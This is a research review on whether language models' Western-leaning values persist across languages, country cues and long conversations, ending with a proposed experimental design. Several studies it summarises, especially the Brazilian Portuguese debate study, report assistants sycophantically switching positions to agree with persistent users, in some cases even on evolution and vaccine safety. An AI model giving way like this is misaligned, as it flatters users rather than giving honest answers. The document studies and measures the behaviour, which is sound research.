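In the studies by Shen, Chetvergov and their colleagues, the correlations between models' ratings and their choices ranged from about 0.3 to almost zero, which suggests that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing a model's advice. Didenko and colleagues cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task. Negru and colleagues report that models in the advice study by Kharchenko and colleagues could distinguish opposing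 values but did not apply them consistently, even when the prompt named a country.

A model can consistently favor one side even when its survey ratings correlate only weakly with its choices in dilemmas. Suppose it rates every kind of personal freedom at 9 or 10 and then sides with the individual in every dilemma. Its ratings and choices both favor the individual, but they vary too little to correlate. The weak correlations mainly show that a questionnaire can't be used to predict the issues on which a model will depart from its usual position. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants advice about a particular family quarrel.

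Evidence from real conversations is scarce. Jeripity Venkata cites *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic's 2025 analysis of 308,000 conversations with Claude. By his account, Claude expressed values in about 35% of them and emphasized personal autonomy and helping individuals achieve their aims. This fits the advice in his experiment, but it doesn't establish a cultural bias, because the analysis doesn't compare Claude's values with those of users in different countries. The users also chose the topics, and a question such as how to change careers is already about individual choice.

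### Where advice and surveys agree

The clearest finding shared by the advice experiment and the larger survey experiments is that stating the user's country generally had more effect than writing in that country's language. Naming a country hardly changed the small models' responses in the scenarios, but this may be due more to the models' size than to the format.

A study of descriptive writing also suggests that using the local language has limited value. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner, then identified the dishes, books and songs in the texts. The models tended to show more cultural knowledge in English, although the study didn't measure values. This fits the earlier suggestion that models can draw on their knowledge of other cultures most easily in English.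 The researchers also tried Hausa and Yoruba but dropped them because the open-source models' texts were very poor and often unrelated to the prompt.

Didenko and colleagues also found a contrast between family and work in tests with fixed options, similar to the one between marriage and work in the advice. A user in Lagos may therefore find the same model's advice too liberal about her marriage and too cautious about her boss.

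The survey and advice results differ most for Japan. In surveys, the models' default answers are close to those of Japanese people, but users who mention being from Japan get advice about as collectivist as users from China do. Both results can be correct, because the surveys emphasise religion and sexual morality while many of the dilemmas concern duty to family. A model can therefore match Japanese opinion on abortion and still be wrong about what a Japanese family expects of its eldest child.

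## What longer conversations do to expressed values

Most of the experiments so far recorded a model's first reply. People often continue for ten or twenty turns, and by then the model's answers may express different values. Researchers use the term "drift" for such a change within one conversation.

The model itself does not change while someone talks to it. Training has fixed its parameters, and it keeps no memory from one reply to the next. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next word from all of that text. If a user in Cairo has spent nine turns describing her father's illness, her tenth question reaches the model with those nine turns attached. A default answer is simply the answer to a nearly empty conversation. Starting a new chat brings it back, unless the product stores notes about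 its users. (A change from one day to the next is a different matter, because the developer may have altered the model.)

Earlier text can influence an answer about values in three situations. A researcher may ask a whole questionnaire in one conversation, with earlier answers still in view. The user may have been talking about something unrelated, such as chess. Or the user may have argued for a view or revealed their own values. If earlier answers change later ones, the survey procedure is at fault. If an unrelated topic changes the answers, the model's expressed values are unstable. But if the model follows the user's own values, that may be what the user wants.

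### Earlier answers that remain in view

Tao and colleagues asked each of their ten questions separately. Asking all ten in one conversation would be more like interviewing a person, but every answer after the first could then depend on the earlier questions and answers.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured this kind of dependence in practical judgements rather than values. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in one version, 90% "yes" in another and evenly split in a third.

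The earlier answers changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, a small effect (Cohen's d of 0.17). Five earlier turns had as much influence as fifty, and their position in a long conversation made no difference. A run of "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes" answers. Answers shifted about twice as much on items that a model answered inconsistently even in a fresh conversation.

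Two details weaken the result. About 7% of the replies could not be read as yes or no, and if all of them had gone against the effect, d would shrink to about 0.03. The signs are also inconsistent, because Temkit's formula gives positive scores to shifts towards the earlier answers, but the results treat negative scores as such shifts. We therefore have to rely on Temkit's description for the direction of the effect.

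If value questions behave similarly, earlier answers are most likely to shift the answers a model is unsure about. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test of the map, answers varied most on the abortion question. If a model rates abortion either 1 or 10, and its earlier answers make a 1 more likely by five percentage points, its average rating falls by 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 points. When only the wording changed, GPT-4o's answers to this question had a standard deviation of about 0.98 points, more than twice as large. In this example, keeping earlier answers in the conversation would add error, but less than changing the wording does.

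An instruction given at the start of a conversation can lose influence as the conversation continues. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of people close to them. They gave this instruction only in the first turn, then asked 100 questions in the same conversation. They repeated the conversation 50 times for each instruction, shuffling the questions each time so that the questions themselves could not cause a change between early and late answers.

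A judge model scored each answer for benevolence from −10 to 10 by ranking it among reference texts of known strength. The scores moved gradually towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the instruction was to reject benevolence.

Cultural prompting by telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian brought it within 0.36 units of Jordan, but each answer came immediately after the instruction. If a country cue fades as the instructions in Kim and colleagues' study did, a user who mentions Jordan only at the start may get less Jordanian answers an hour later. However, the study tested only one value and no nationality. It also describes no run without an instruction, so it is unclear whether the models were returning to their defaults or just giving more moderate answers.

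### After an unrelated conversation

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) asked whether small talk changes the values a model expresses. They tested 21 models, all now obsolete, from families such as Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. Each model first chatted about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The model then answered a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers asked each item separately after the same chat, so the model never saw its earlier answers.

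They borrowed two measures from research on how people's values change over the years:

- **Rank-order stability** is high if the same individuals score highest on a value each time. If Jack cares more about tradition than Jane does after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about poetry.
- **Ipsative stability** is high if one individual ranks the ten values in the same order each time. If Jack cares more about tradition than about power after one chat, he should also do so after the other.

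Both are correlations, and one can fall while the other stays high, as in this invented example with three characters played by the same model:

| Character | Benevolence, after a short chat | Power, after a short chat | Benevolence, after a long chat | Power, after a long chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| B | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

All three characters put benevolence above power both times, so each character's ranking of the two values is stable. But the order of the characters on benevolence changes from A, B, C to B, C, A, because they are nearly identical after the long chat and small chance differences determine their order.

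Kovač and colleagues found this pattern in Mixtral, the most stable model they tested, when it played 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. A further analysis confirmed that the characters' values were becoming more alike. Even in short chats, the models were less stable than people, whose rank-order stability was 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28 in two earlier studies.

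The models' values were more stable when they played no character. Ipsative stability was 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen 72B, but only 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. In the models that the researchers tested further, this stability did not decline as the conversation grew longer.

The better models mostly kept their default priorities through an unrelated chat, so there is little reason to expect cultural bias to fade during a conversation about an unrelated topic such as chess. Assigned identities did fade, at least in the one model that the researchers tested at length. A model's portrayals of an Egyptian and a Dane may therefore become more alike as the conversation continues. The study did not compare any answers with national averages.

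### Drift that levels off

The evidence so far suggests that drift does not keep growing as a conversation gets longer. The effect in Temkit's experiment had reached its full size after five turns, and Mixtral's rank-order stability barely fell between 35 messages (0.166) and 43 (0.162).

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied the question most directly. They gave several open-weight models a goal and compared their predictions at each turn with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

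D = Σ q(w) × log(q(w) / p(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next word w, q is the probability that the tested model gives it, and p is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it. D is zero if the two agree exactly. In one task, the model had to write three bullet points in a formal tone while the user increasingly asked for something chattier. In another, it played a customer who was shopping or booking a flight.

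D fluctuated but did not keep rising. To describe this, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, the divergence D tends to shrink when it is above −a/b and grow when it is below. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, for example, this balancing level is 20, so the expected change is −2 from 24 and +2 from 16. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4, and it dropped to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

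The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and this kind of regression tends to produce a negative b in such short series even when nothing pulls D back. The plain curves also stayed within a band, which is better evidence. But D measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1 on tasks such as booking flights. If both models yielded to the user in the same way, D would not change.

If reminding a model of its goal reduces drift, repeating a country cue may also keep a culturally prompted model closer to its instruction, although Dongre and colleagues did not test values.

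### When the user takes a side

Users seldom state their values outright, but their objections make those values fairly clear. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations between two models in *Model vs. User*. Gemma 4 31B played the user, and the assistant was Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. The ten English scenarios each had a fixed opening message and ten turns. Half set self-direction against security and half set universalism against power, which are pairs from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

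The researchers measured the assistant's values with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, rather than by asking the assistant about them or having a judge read its advice. They trained the probe on texts that people had labelled with Schwartz's values. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher about 83% of the time. After each reply, they subtracted the standardised score for security from that for self-direction, or power from universalism.

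When nobody promoted a value, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and, less strongly, towards universalism. For two of them, the lean towards universalism was small compared with the variation between scenarios. The table shows how the score changed from the first turn to the last. Positive numbers mean a move towards self-direction or universalism.

| Assistant | Pair of values | User promotes neither | User promotes self-direction or universalism | User promotes security or power |
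|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Self-direction and security | −0.87 | −0.70 | −1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-direction and security | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Self-direction and security | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 14B | Universalism and power | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Universalism and power | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Universalism and power | −0.01 | 0.80 | −0.24 |

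Five of the six scores moved noticeably even when the user promoted neither value, but not all in the same direction. Qwen favoured self-direction strongly in its first replies and more mildly in later ones, so a test of single replies overstates its preference. The Llama models moved a little further towards self-direction, so the same test understates theirs.

The values the user promoted also affected the replies. Because the opening message was the same each time, subtracting the last column from the one before it gives roughly the gap between the final replies to users who promoted opposite values. That gap averages 0.87 for universalism and power, about twice the 0.45 for self-direction and security. Averaged over the ten turns, the assistants' replies shifted to favor power when the user promoted it, but when the user promoted security, they moved toward it and still favored self-direction.

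Liscio and colleagues then pushed the assistant as well, using a single instruction, repeated instructions or changes to its internal activity. For each of the 24 combinations of model, method and pair of values, the user pushed toward one value while the researchers pushed the assistant toward the other, and then the two sides swapped values, which made 48 cases. In 39 of them, the average score ended on the side of the value that the model had favoured at the start, whether the user or the researchers were pushing toward it.

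This finding is less surprising than it sounds, because two equal and opposite pushes would cancel out and leave the model at its default, which already lies on the favoured side of zero. The 39 cases therefore show that the opposing push was rarely strong enough to overcome both the other push and the default. Some of these wins were also brief. When Qwen was instructed to favour self-direction and the user promoted security, its score started at 2.10 but was between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on.

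Instructions to go against the model's default values wore off in several cases. In one, the instruction and the user both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. Its score moved that way for three or four turns, then reversed, and was back on the side of universalism by the seventh. Altering the model's internal activity had a more lasting effect but could make the text incoherent. When the researchers used this method to push the same model strongly towards security, it repeated itself endlessly, and a judge's rating of its coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28. Dang and colleagues used a related technique to bring a small model's choices near India's, but their scenarios needed only one choice at a time.

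Zero on this study's scale is the average of the texts used to train the probe, so a positive score does not mean that a model values self-direction more than Jordanians or any other group do. No human readers checked whether the scores matched what the replies conveyed. The simulated user may also have been more single-minded than a real one.

### Five turns of argument in Portuguese

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) examined what 13 assistants wrote in Brazilian Portuguese when discussing 38 claims about Brazilian politics, moral questions, science and economics. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In some conversations the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, with growing insistence, and in others the user argued without ever asking for it. After five turns,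 Qwen3.5 judged whether the assistant's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

The researchers classed an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it supported the claim when the user did and opposed it when the user did. They classed it as holding a position if it took the same side with at least two of the three users and never took the opposite one. The table gives the share of topics in each class for eight of the assistants.

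| Assistant | Sycophantic when asked for an opinion | Sycophantic in debate | Holds a position in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 10.5% |
| Sabiá-4 | 60.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 2.6% |

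The median sycophancy rate across all 13 assistants was 50% when the user asked questions and 79% when the user argued. Nogueira and colleagues say debate raises sycophancy two- to threefold, but the medians imply a factor of about 1.6. The assistants differed strikingly. Sabiá-4, made by Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company where most of the researchers work, gave way on almost every topic, so a local developer does not guarantee firmer local opinions.

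The researchers had the judge rate every turn of 300 randomly chosen conversations. Of the 289 with valid ratings throughout, only 31.5% kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. When the user took a side, 44% of conversations began with a verdict that did not match that side and ended with one that did.

Some of this instability comes from the judge, which gave the same verdict 92% of the time when the researchers reworded its instructions. At that error rate, about a fifth of conversations with no real change would appear to change at least once in five turns. Those errors don't explain most of the observed changes. But the most common changes were from neutral to agreement or disagreement, so many of the assistants were taking a side for the first time rather than reversing an earlier opinion.

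A separate test started from opinions that the assistants did hold. The researchers selected 200 cases in which an assistant had taken a side when debating with an undecided user, and had a model playing a new user argue the opposite. Opus 4.6 persuaded the assistant in 71% of cases, and two weaker models did so in about 59%. As assistants, Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 were harder to persuade, and gave way in only 6% to 27% of cases.

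Two of the claims, that same-sex marriage is legitimate and that Brazil should decriminalise abortion, resemble questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. When users asked directly, seven of the nine large assistants consistently or mostly supported same-sex marriage, whatever the user thought. In debate, only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 kept the same classification. An assistant that would give the liberal answer in a survey can therefore stop giving it when a user argues against it, at least when the user is as persistent as these were.

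### Groups of agents with assigned values

Social scientists have begun to let language models talk to one another as stand-ins for people. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based about 1,200 such agents on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each agent was given a respondent's age, country, religion, job and similar details. It was also given a high, medium or low position on each axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, based on the respondent's answers to the ten questions. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Gemma 4 E4B.

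The agents met in pairs from different cultures to discuss topics such as water limits for farmers, remote work and the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next. A judge model then placed each agent's expressed values on the two axes.

By the stricter of two standards, most agents did not express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. Only 44% of GPT-4o's agents, 45% of Gemini's and 32% of Gemma's did. Later drift was rarer, affecting 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4% of them respectively. These drift rates are probably too low, because the researchers compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two.

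In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues also removed the personal details and left only the assigned values. The share of agents that matched their values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, so the details meant to make the agents more realistic seem to have interfered with their values. Agents instructed to be persuasive were also much less likely to express their assigned values.

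Some of the errors pointed away from the West. About 10% of the agents began with traditional and survival values, the group furthest from Finland on the map. By the end, the judge placed 18% of GPT-4o's agents, 37% of Gemini's and 39% of Gemma's there. The topics may explain this, since agents discussing farm prices or unemployment benefits are likely to argue about economic security, which counts as a survival value. The main shift into this group also persisted without the personal details, so stereotypes about nationality or religion cannot be the whole cause. The values a model appears to favour in conversation can therefore depend on the topic, as they did in single replies, where advice about marriage was more individualist than advice about work.

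### Distance from national populations

The agent experiment is the only study here that uses the axes of the map. It compares each agent with one respondent's profile using three broad levels, so it does not measure the distance between a model's default position and a country. The other studies measured yes-or-no judgements, benevolence scores, correlations between questionnaires, divergence from GPT-4.1, probe scores or a judge's verdicts. None of these measures can show whether a model moved closer to Jordan or Brazil between the first and tenth turns.

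The gap is widest outside English. The Portuguese debates come closest to filling it, but they don't compare the models' views with those of Brazilians. *CultureConverse* (2026) can simulate multilingual, multi-turn conversations, focusing on culturally grounded assistance in East and Southeast Asia. No study seems to have given a model the same values survey at several points in a non-English conversation and compared the answers with a national sample, so it is unknown whether the Western lean persists through a long conversation in a language such as Arabic.

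### Whether following the user removes the lean

Suppose a user in Amman argues for five turns that religion should guide how children are brought up, and the model comes to agree with her. Its answer is now closer to the Jordanian average than its default was, so the gap has narrowed for her in that conversation. But the model has adapted to her opinion rather than to Jordanian opinion in general. If a secular neighbour argued the opposite, the same model would come to agree with him, and its answer would move away from the Jordanian average.

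The result could still look like strong cultural alignment. If nine in ten Jordanian users argued for religious upbringing and the model agreed with each of them, its final answers would match the population's views even if it had no information about Jordan. In the Portuguese experiment, some assistants also changed their answers to agree with users who disputed evolution or the safety of vaccines, so their agreement on moral questions is poor evidence of sensitivity to Brazilian culture.

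A better sign of adaptation would be a change on topics that the user had not yet mentioned. After the argument about religion, the woman in Amman might ask whether her son should take a job abroad. The model's advice should also be closer to what people around her would say if it had inferred her outlook, but much the same as before the argument if it had merely conceded a point. None of these studies included a question on a second topic after an argument over the first.

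People who don't argue may see more of the model's lean as the conversation goes on. In the Portuguese experiment, when an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, the assistants took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn, often after an initial disclaimer that they had no opinions. Undecided users who press for an opinion therefore get the model's own tendency when it is most likely to influence them.

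The two studies of user pressure differ on how completely a model follows the user. In the Portuguese debates, most assistants ended up on whichever side the user argued. In the English scenarios, users who promoted security moved the probe scores but did not, on average, bring the assistants over to their side. Much of this difference may come from the measures. A judge's verdict on the last reply can change completely, while an average over ten turns still includes the first reply, written before the user had pushed. A model could also concede a claim but keep reasoning in terms of personal choice, and a verdict of "agree" would not show this.

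In most current models, then, following the user hides the lean more than it shrinks it. The change depends on how ready the user is to argue, may be limited to the disputed topic, and disappears in the next conversation. The more resistant models, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, seldom flatter users, but if their defaults are far from a user's values, arguing will not bring them much closer.

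## Experiments that would settle the question

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two things and kept the rest fixed. That approach can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has these horizontal coordinates on the Inglehart-Welzel map:

| | First turn | Tenth turn |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 3.5 | 2.0 |

In this example, starting from English in the first turn, changing only the language or only the turn shifts the lean by 0.1. Researchers who add the two shifts would expect 3.4 in Arabic at the tenth turn and conclude that the lean persists. The actual value is 2.0, because the language makes a large difference only after ten turns. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting it requires testing Arabic at the tenth turn directly.

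### A study that crosses the factors

A crossed design includes every combination of its factors. One that covers all the changes discussed so far could look like this:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | English, Arabic, Spanish, Finnish | 4 |
| Country cue | None, United States, Ghana, Jordan, Libya, Spain, Mexico, Finland | 8 |
| Earlier conversation | None, nine turns of neutral chat, nine turns about the user's own life | 3 |
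| Questions | Ten map questions, 30 other WVS questions, ten requests for advice | 50 |
| Wordings | Three versions of each question, each with four versions of the instructions | 12 |
| Runs | Two, 25 days apart (one for advice) | 2 |

The experiment includes two countries for each of English, Arabic and Spanish, so a shift in the answers to Arabic prompts could be towards Jordan, Libya, both or neither. It also pairs every country cue with every language, so some Arabic prompts come from a user in Finland. This separates the effect of the language from the effect of the model's guess about the user's nationality.

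The 30 extra questions come from the World Values Survey (WVS) because many of its respondents answered both these and the ten map questions. A researcher can use their answers to work out what each extra answer predicts about a person's map coordinates, which puts both sets of questions on one scale. No such conversion exists for advice, so a researcher would need to compare the models' advice separately with what people in each country would advise.

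The earlier conversation would follow a script in all four languages, including the assistant's replies. Each survey question would go in a separate copy of that conversation, so that no earlier survey answer could influence the response. The personal chat might cover a family and a job without naming a country or taking a side on any survey topic. Comparing it with neutral chat of equal length would show whether the content matters or only the number of turns. Scripted replies may differ from what a model would write, so each model should produce its own replies in a smaller test.

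The experiments should vary the instructions as much as the questions. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open-weight models answer personality questionnaires as five different people. They combined five versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the question and the answer labels, which made 625 prompts for every person and question. In most models, changing the instructions or labels (such as A to E instead of 1 to 5) changed the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. For many questions, these superficial changes affected the answers more than which person the model was playing. Testing synonyms for "person", as the original map study did, would miss much of this variation.

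### Dividing up the variation

Generalisability theory is a method for working out how much each part of such a design contributes to the differences between scores. Psychologists developed it for measurements that depend on the choice of test questions, raters and occasions. For a single model, the equation is

Y = μ + L + K + T + Q + LK + LT + KT + LQ + KQ + TQ + … + W + WQ + e

Y is one answer in map units and μ is the average of all answers. L, K, T and Q are the amounts by which the language, the country cue, the earlier conversation and the question raise or lower the answer, averaged over everything else. A pair of letters is an interaction, the amount by which the combined effect of two factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. The dots are interactions of three or more factors. W is the effect of a wording on all questions, WQ is its additional effect on one question,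 and e is whatever remains, including random variation between runs. *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* gives the same kind of equation for people, questions and countries.

In the invented example, μ is 3.15. The language and the turn each raise or lower the coordinate by 0.40, and their interaction raises or lowers it by 0.35, so the value for Arabic at the tenth turn is 3.15 − 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.35 = 2.0. Squaring the three effects gives variances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.1225, or 36%, 36% and 28% of the total. Language accounts for 36% of the variance even though it hardly matters in the first turn, so a researcher should look at the interaction before interpreting that share.

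Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, distinguish fixed factors, where the conclusions apply only to the levels tested, from random factors, where the tested levels stand for many others. Languages and countries are fixed here because the researcher chose each for a reason. Wordings are random because no particular wording is of interest in itself. Questions are fixed if the claim is about a position on the ten-question map and random if it is about a model's values in general.

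Rocha and colleagues also warn about hidden factors, which have only one level in a study. If a study uses just one Arabic wording, the effect of that wording can't be separated from the effect of Arabic. The eleven-language survey experiment had this weakness. Even with twelve wordings, an Arabic wording is never quite the same as its English counterpart, so the analysis should treat each wording as belonging to only one language.

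When models differ in how they react to wording, adding more questions can't make up for testing too few wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found this with probes, which read information from a model's internal activity. Larger models scored higher or lower than smaller ones in the same family depending on the wording of the prompt. Averaging over prompts could fix the comparison, but averaging over more test items could not.

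### Showing that a shift is small

To say that a bias persists is to say that it did not change much. Ordinary significance tests are poor evidence for this, because a study that is too small can miss a large change. Suppose a model's answers shift by 0.3 units between English and Arabic, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.3. The shift is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.79, so the true shift could be large.

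In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a bound, the smallest shift that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out shifts that large in either direction. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, this means checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the bound. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. A shift can pass this test and still be statistically significant. For example, a shift of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so it differs significantly from zero but passes if the bound is larger than about 0.23.

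A reasonable bound would be about 0.4 units, a tenth of the distance between Finland and Jordan, which are at least 3.90 units apart on Tao and colleagues' map. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used similar reasoning to compare eight models. It set a bound of 5 percentage points because the gap between those models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the test with bounds of 3 and 7. The new study could also test a stricter bound of 0.2 and a more lenient one of 0.8. It would have to standardise answers in the same way as Tao and colleagues, because the distances come from their map.

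Researchers have to set the equivalence bound before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its bounds from the results, so it reports only that the data exclude effects above a certain size and does not claim equivalence. In one replication, that size was 0.427, which is too large to be useful, and the paper advises treating the result as inconclusive.

The bound also determines how precise the study must be. If the true shift is zero, the standard error must be at most 0.4 / (1.64 + 1.28), or 0.137, for the study to have an 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, but with that value each test has an 80% chance of passing and the chance of passing both is only 60%. If there is a real but harmless shift of 0.2, the study needs about three times as much data.

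### How many wordings and questions

Nguyen and Ahmad's published table shows that a fixed number of calls gives a more precise average when spread over many wordings than when used to repeat one. On the abortion question, GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.98 points between wordings and 1.03 between runs. If these are separate sources of error, ten runs of one wording give an average with a standard error of √(0.98² + 1.03²/10), or 1.03 points. One run of each of ten wordings takes the same number of calls but gives a standard error of √((0.98² + 1.03²)/10), or 0.45 points.

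The number of questions matters too. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each question gives its own estimate of the shift from English to Arabic in map units, and that the researcher averages these estimates. The following standard deviations are invented:

- The true shift differs between questions by 0.6.
- A wording affects all answers by 0.2.
- It affects the answer to a particular question by a further 0.5.
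- Runs of the same prompt differ by 0.4.

With q questions, w wordings per language and r runs, the squared standard error is

0.36/q + 2 × (0.04/w + 0.25/(q × w) + 0.16/(q × w × r))

The numerators are the squared standard deviations. The factor of 2 is there because wordings and runs add error to both the English and the Arabic averages.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Calls per language | Standard error |
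|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 120 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 120 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 48 | 1 | 480 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 12 | 1 | 480 | 0.13 |

Only the last design reaches the required standard error of 0.137. With ten questions, the standard error cannot fall below 0.19, however many wordings are added, because the model might shift unusually far on those ten. With 40 questions, 11 wordings are enough. If the claim is only about the ten map questions, the first term of the formula disappears and nine wordings are enough.

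Rocha and colleagues describe reliability coefficients that divide the true variation by the total variation. Such a coefficient falls when the models being compared are alike, just as the noise-to-signal ratio rises. The standard error does not have this problem and can be compared directly with the bound.

### What would count for and against persistence

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting data. It matters here because a researcher with 96 conditions and 12 wordings could find some combination to support almost any conclusion. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the system prompts in advance and reporting at least one alternative. They also recommend dropping questions with a ratio above 1, which in their data would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. That could discard the questions on which all models lean the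 same way, so the study should keep them and report the results with and without them.

The table lists rules for each meaning of "persist". The lean is the model's average distance from Jordan, Libya and Ghana minus its distance from Finland. GPT-4o's default answers in English have a lean of 3.82.

| Claim | Counts for persistence | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates stay the same | On both axes, the 90% interval for the shift lies between −0.4 and 0.4 | On at least one axis, the whole interval lies beyond 0.4 in either direction |
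| The model leans the same way | The whole interval for the lean lies above 0.4 | The whole interval lies below 0.4 |
| The model stays as far from local people | The whole interval for the reduction in distance lies below 0.4 | The whole interval lies above 0.4 |

Any other result is inconclusive. Suppose prompting GPT-4o in Arabic moved it 1.5 units straight towards Jordan, and the estimate were precise. That would be evidence that the model's coordinates and its distance from Jordanians change with the language, but that it still leans the same way. The rule about distance doesn't work for Finland, because a model that starts 0.20 units away can't move 0.4 units closer.

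The main test should be the hardest realistic one, with 40 questions in Arabic at the tenth turn, after the chat about the user's life and without a country cue. A separate rule should cover whether the effect of language grows over the conversation. If the whole interval for the increase in the English-Arabic shift from the first turn to the tenth is above 0.4 units, tests of single replies understate the effect of language. Using the same wordings at both turns makes this comparison more precise, because any effect a wording has at both turns cancels out.

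### Translators, raters and judges

The three versions of each question would be the official translation, a new translation and a question on the same topic by a local writer who has not seen the original. The new translations could follow the procedure in Harzing (2005), *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* One person translated the questionnaire and another translated it back into English, and they discussed the differences only after both had finished. A third bilingual person helped with the remaining difficulties, and the coordinator compared the English versions across all languages. Researchers would have to collect human answers to the locally written questions, because no national sample has seen them.

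Human raters from each country should score a random share of the advice, alongside several judge models, because judges can differ widely. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyses a safety benchmark in which the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. However, Schwager and colleagues found that instructions had a large effect in personality questionnaires. The main source of error therefore depends on the task, and researchers have to measure it before deciding where to spend money.

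### Bilingual people as a comparison

Part of the distance between a model's English answers and Jordanians' Arabic answers may come from the language rather than the model, because Jordanians might answer the same questions differently in English.

There is good evidence that people answer differently depending on the language of a questionnaire. Harzing gave a questionnaire about values, ideal jobs and choice of courses to 3,419 students in 24 countries. Half of each national group received it in English and half in their own language. The countries differed more in the native-language version on 64 of the 68 questions, and the difference between versions was significant for 58 of these. A survey in English therefore makes people from different countries look more alike than they do in their own languages. If a model's answers move closer to those of Jordanians when the questions are in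 Arabic, it may be reproducing a human pattern.

Language can also affect behaviour. In one experiment from *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, 2,065 bilingual people in India were randomly assigned to rate images in a study conducted in Hindi or English. When the study was in English, payment for extra work produced 51.8% more effort than a message about what other people do, compared with only 27.0% more in Hindi. The researchers warn against concluding that English simply makes people think like Americans. In India, English is also the language of higher education and status.

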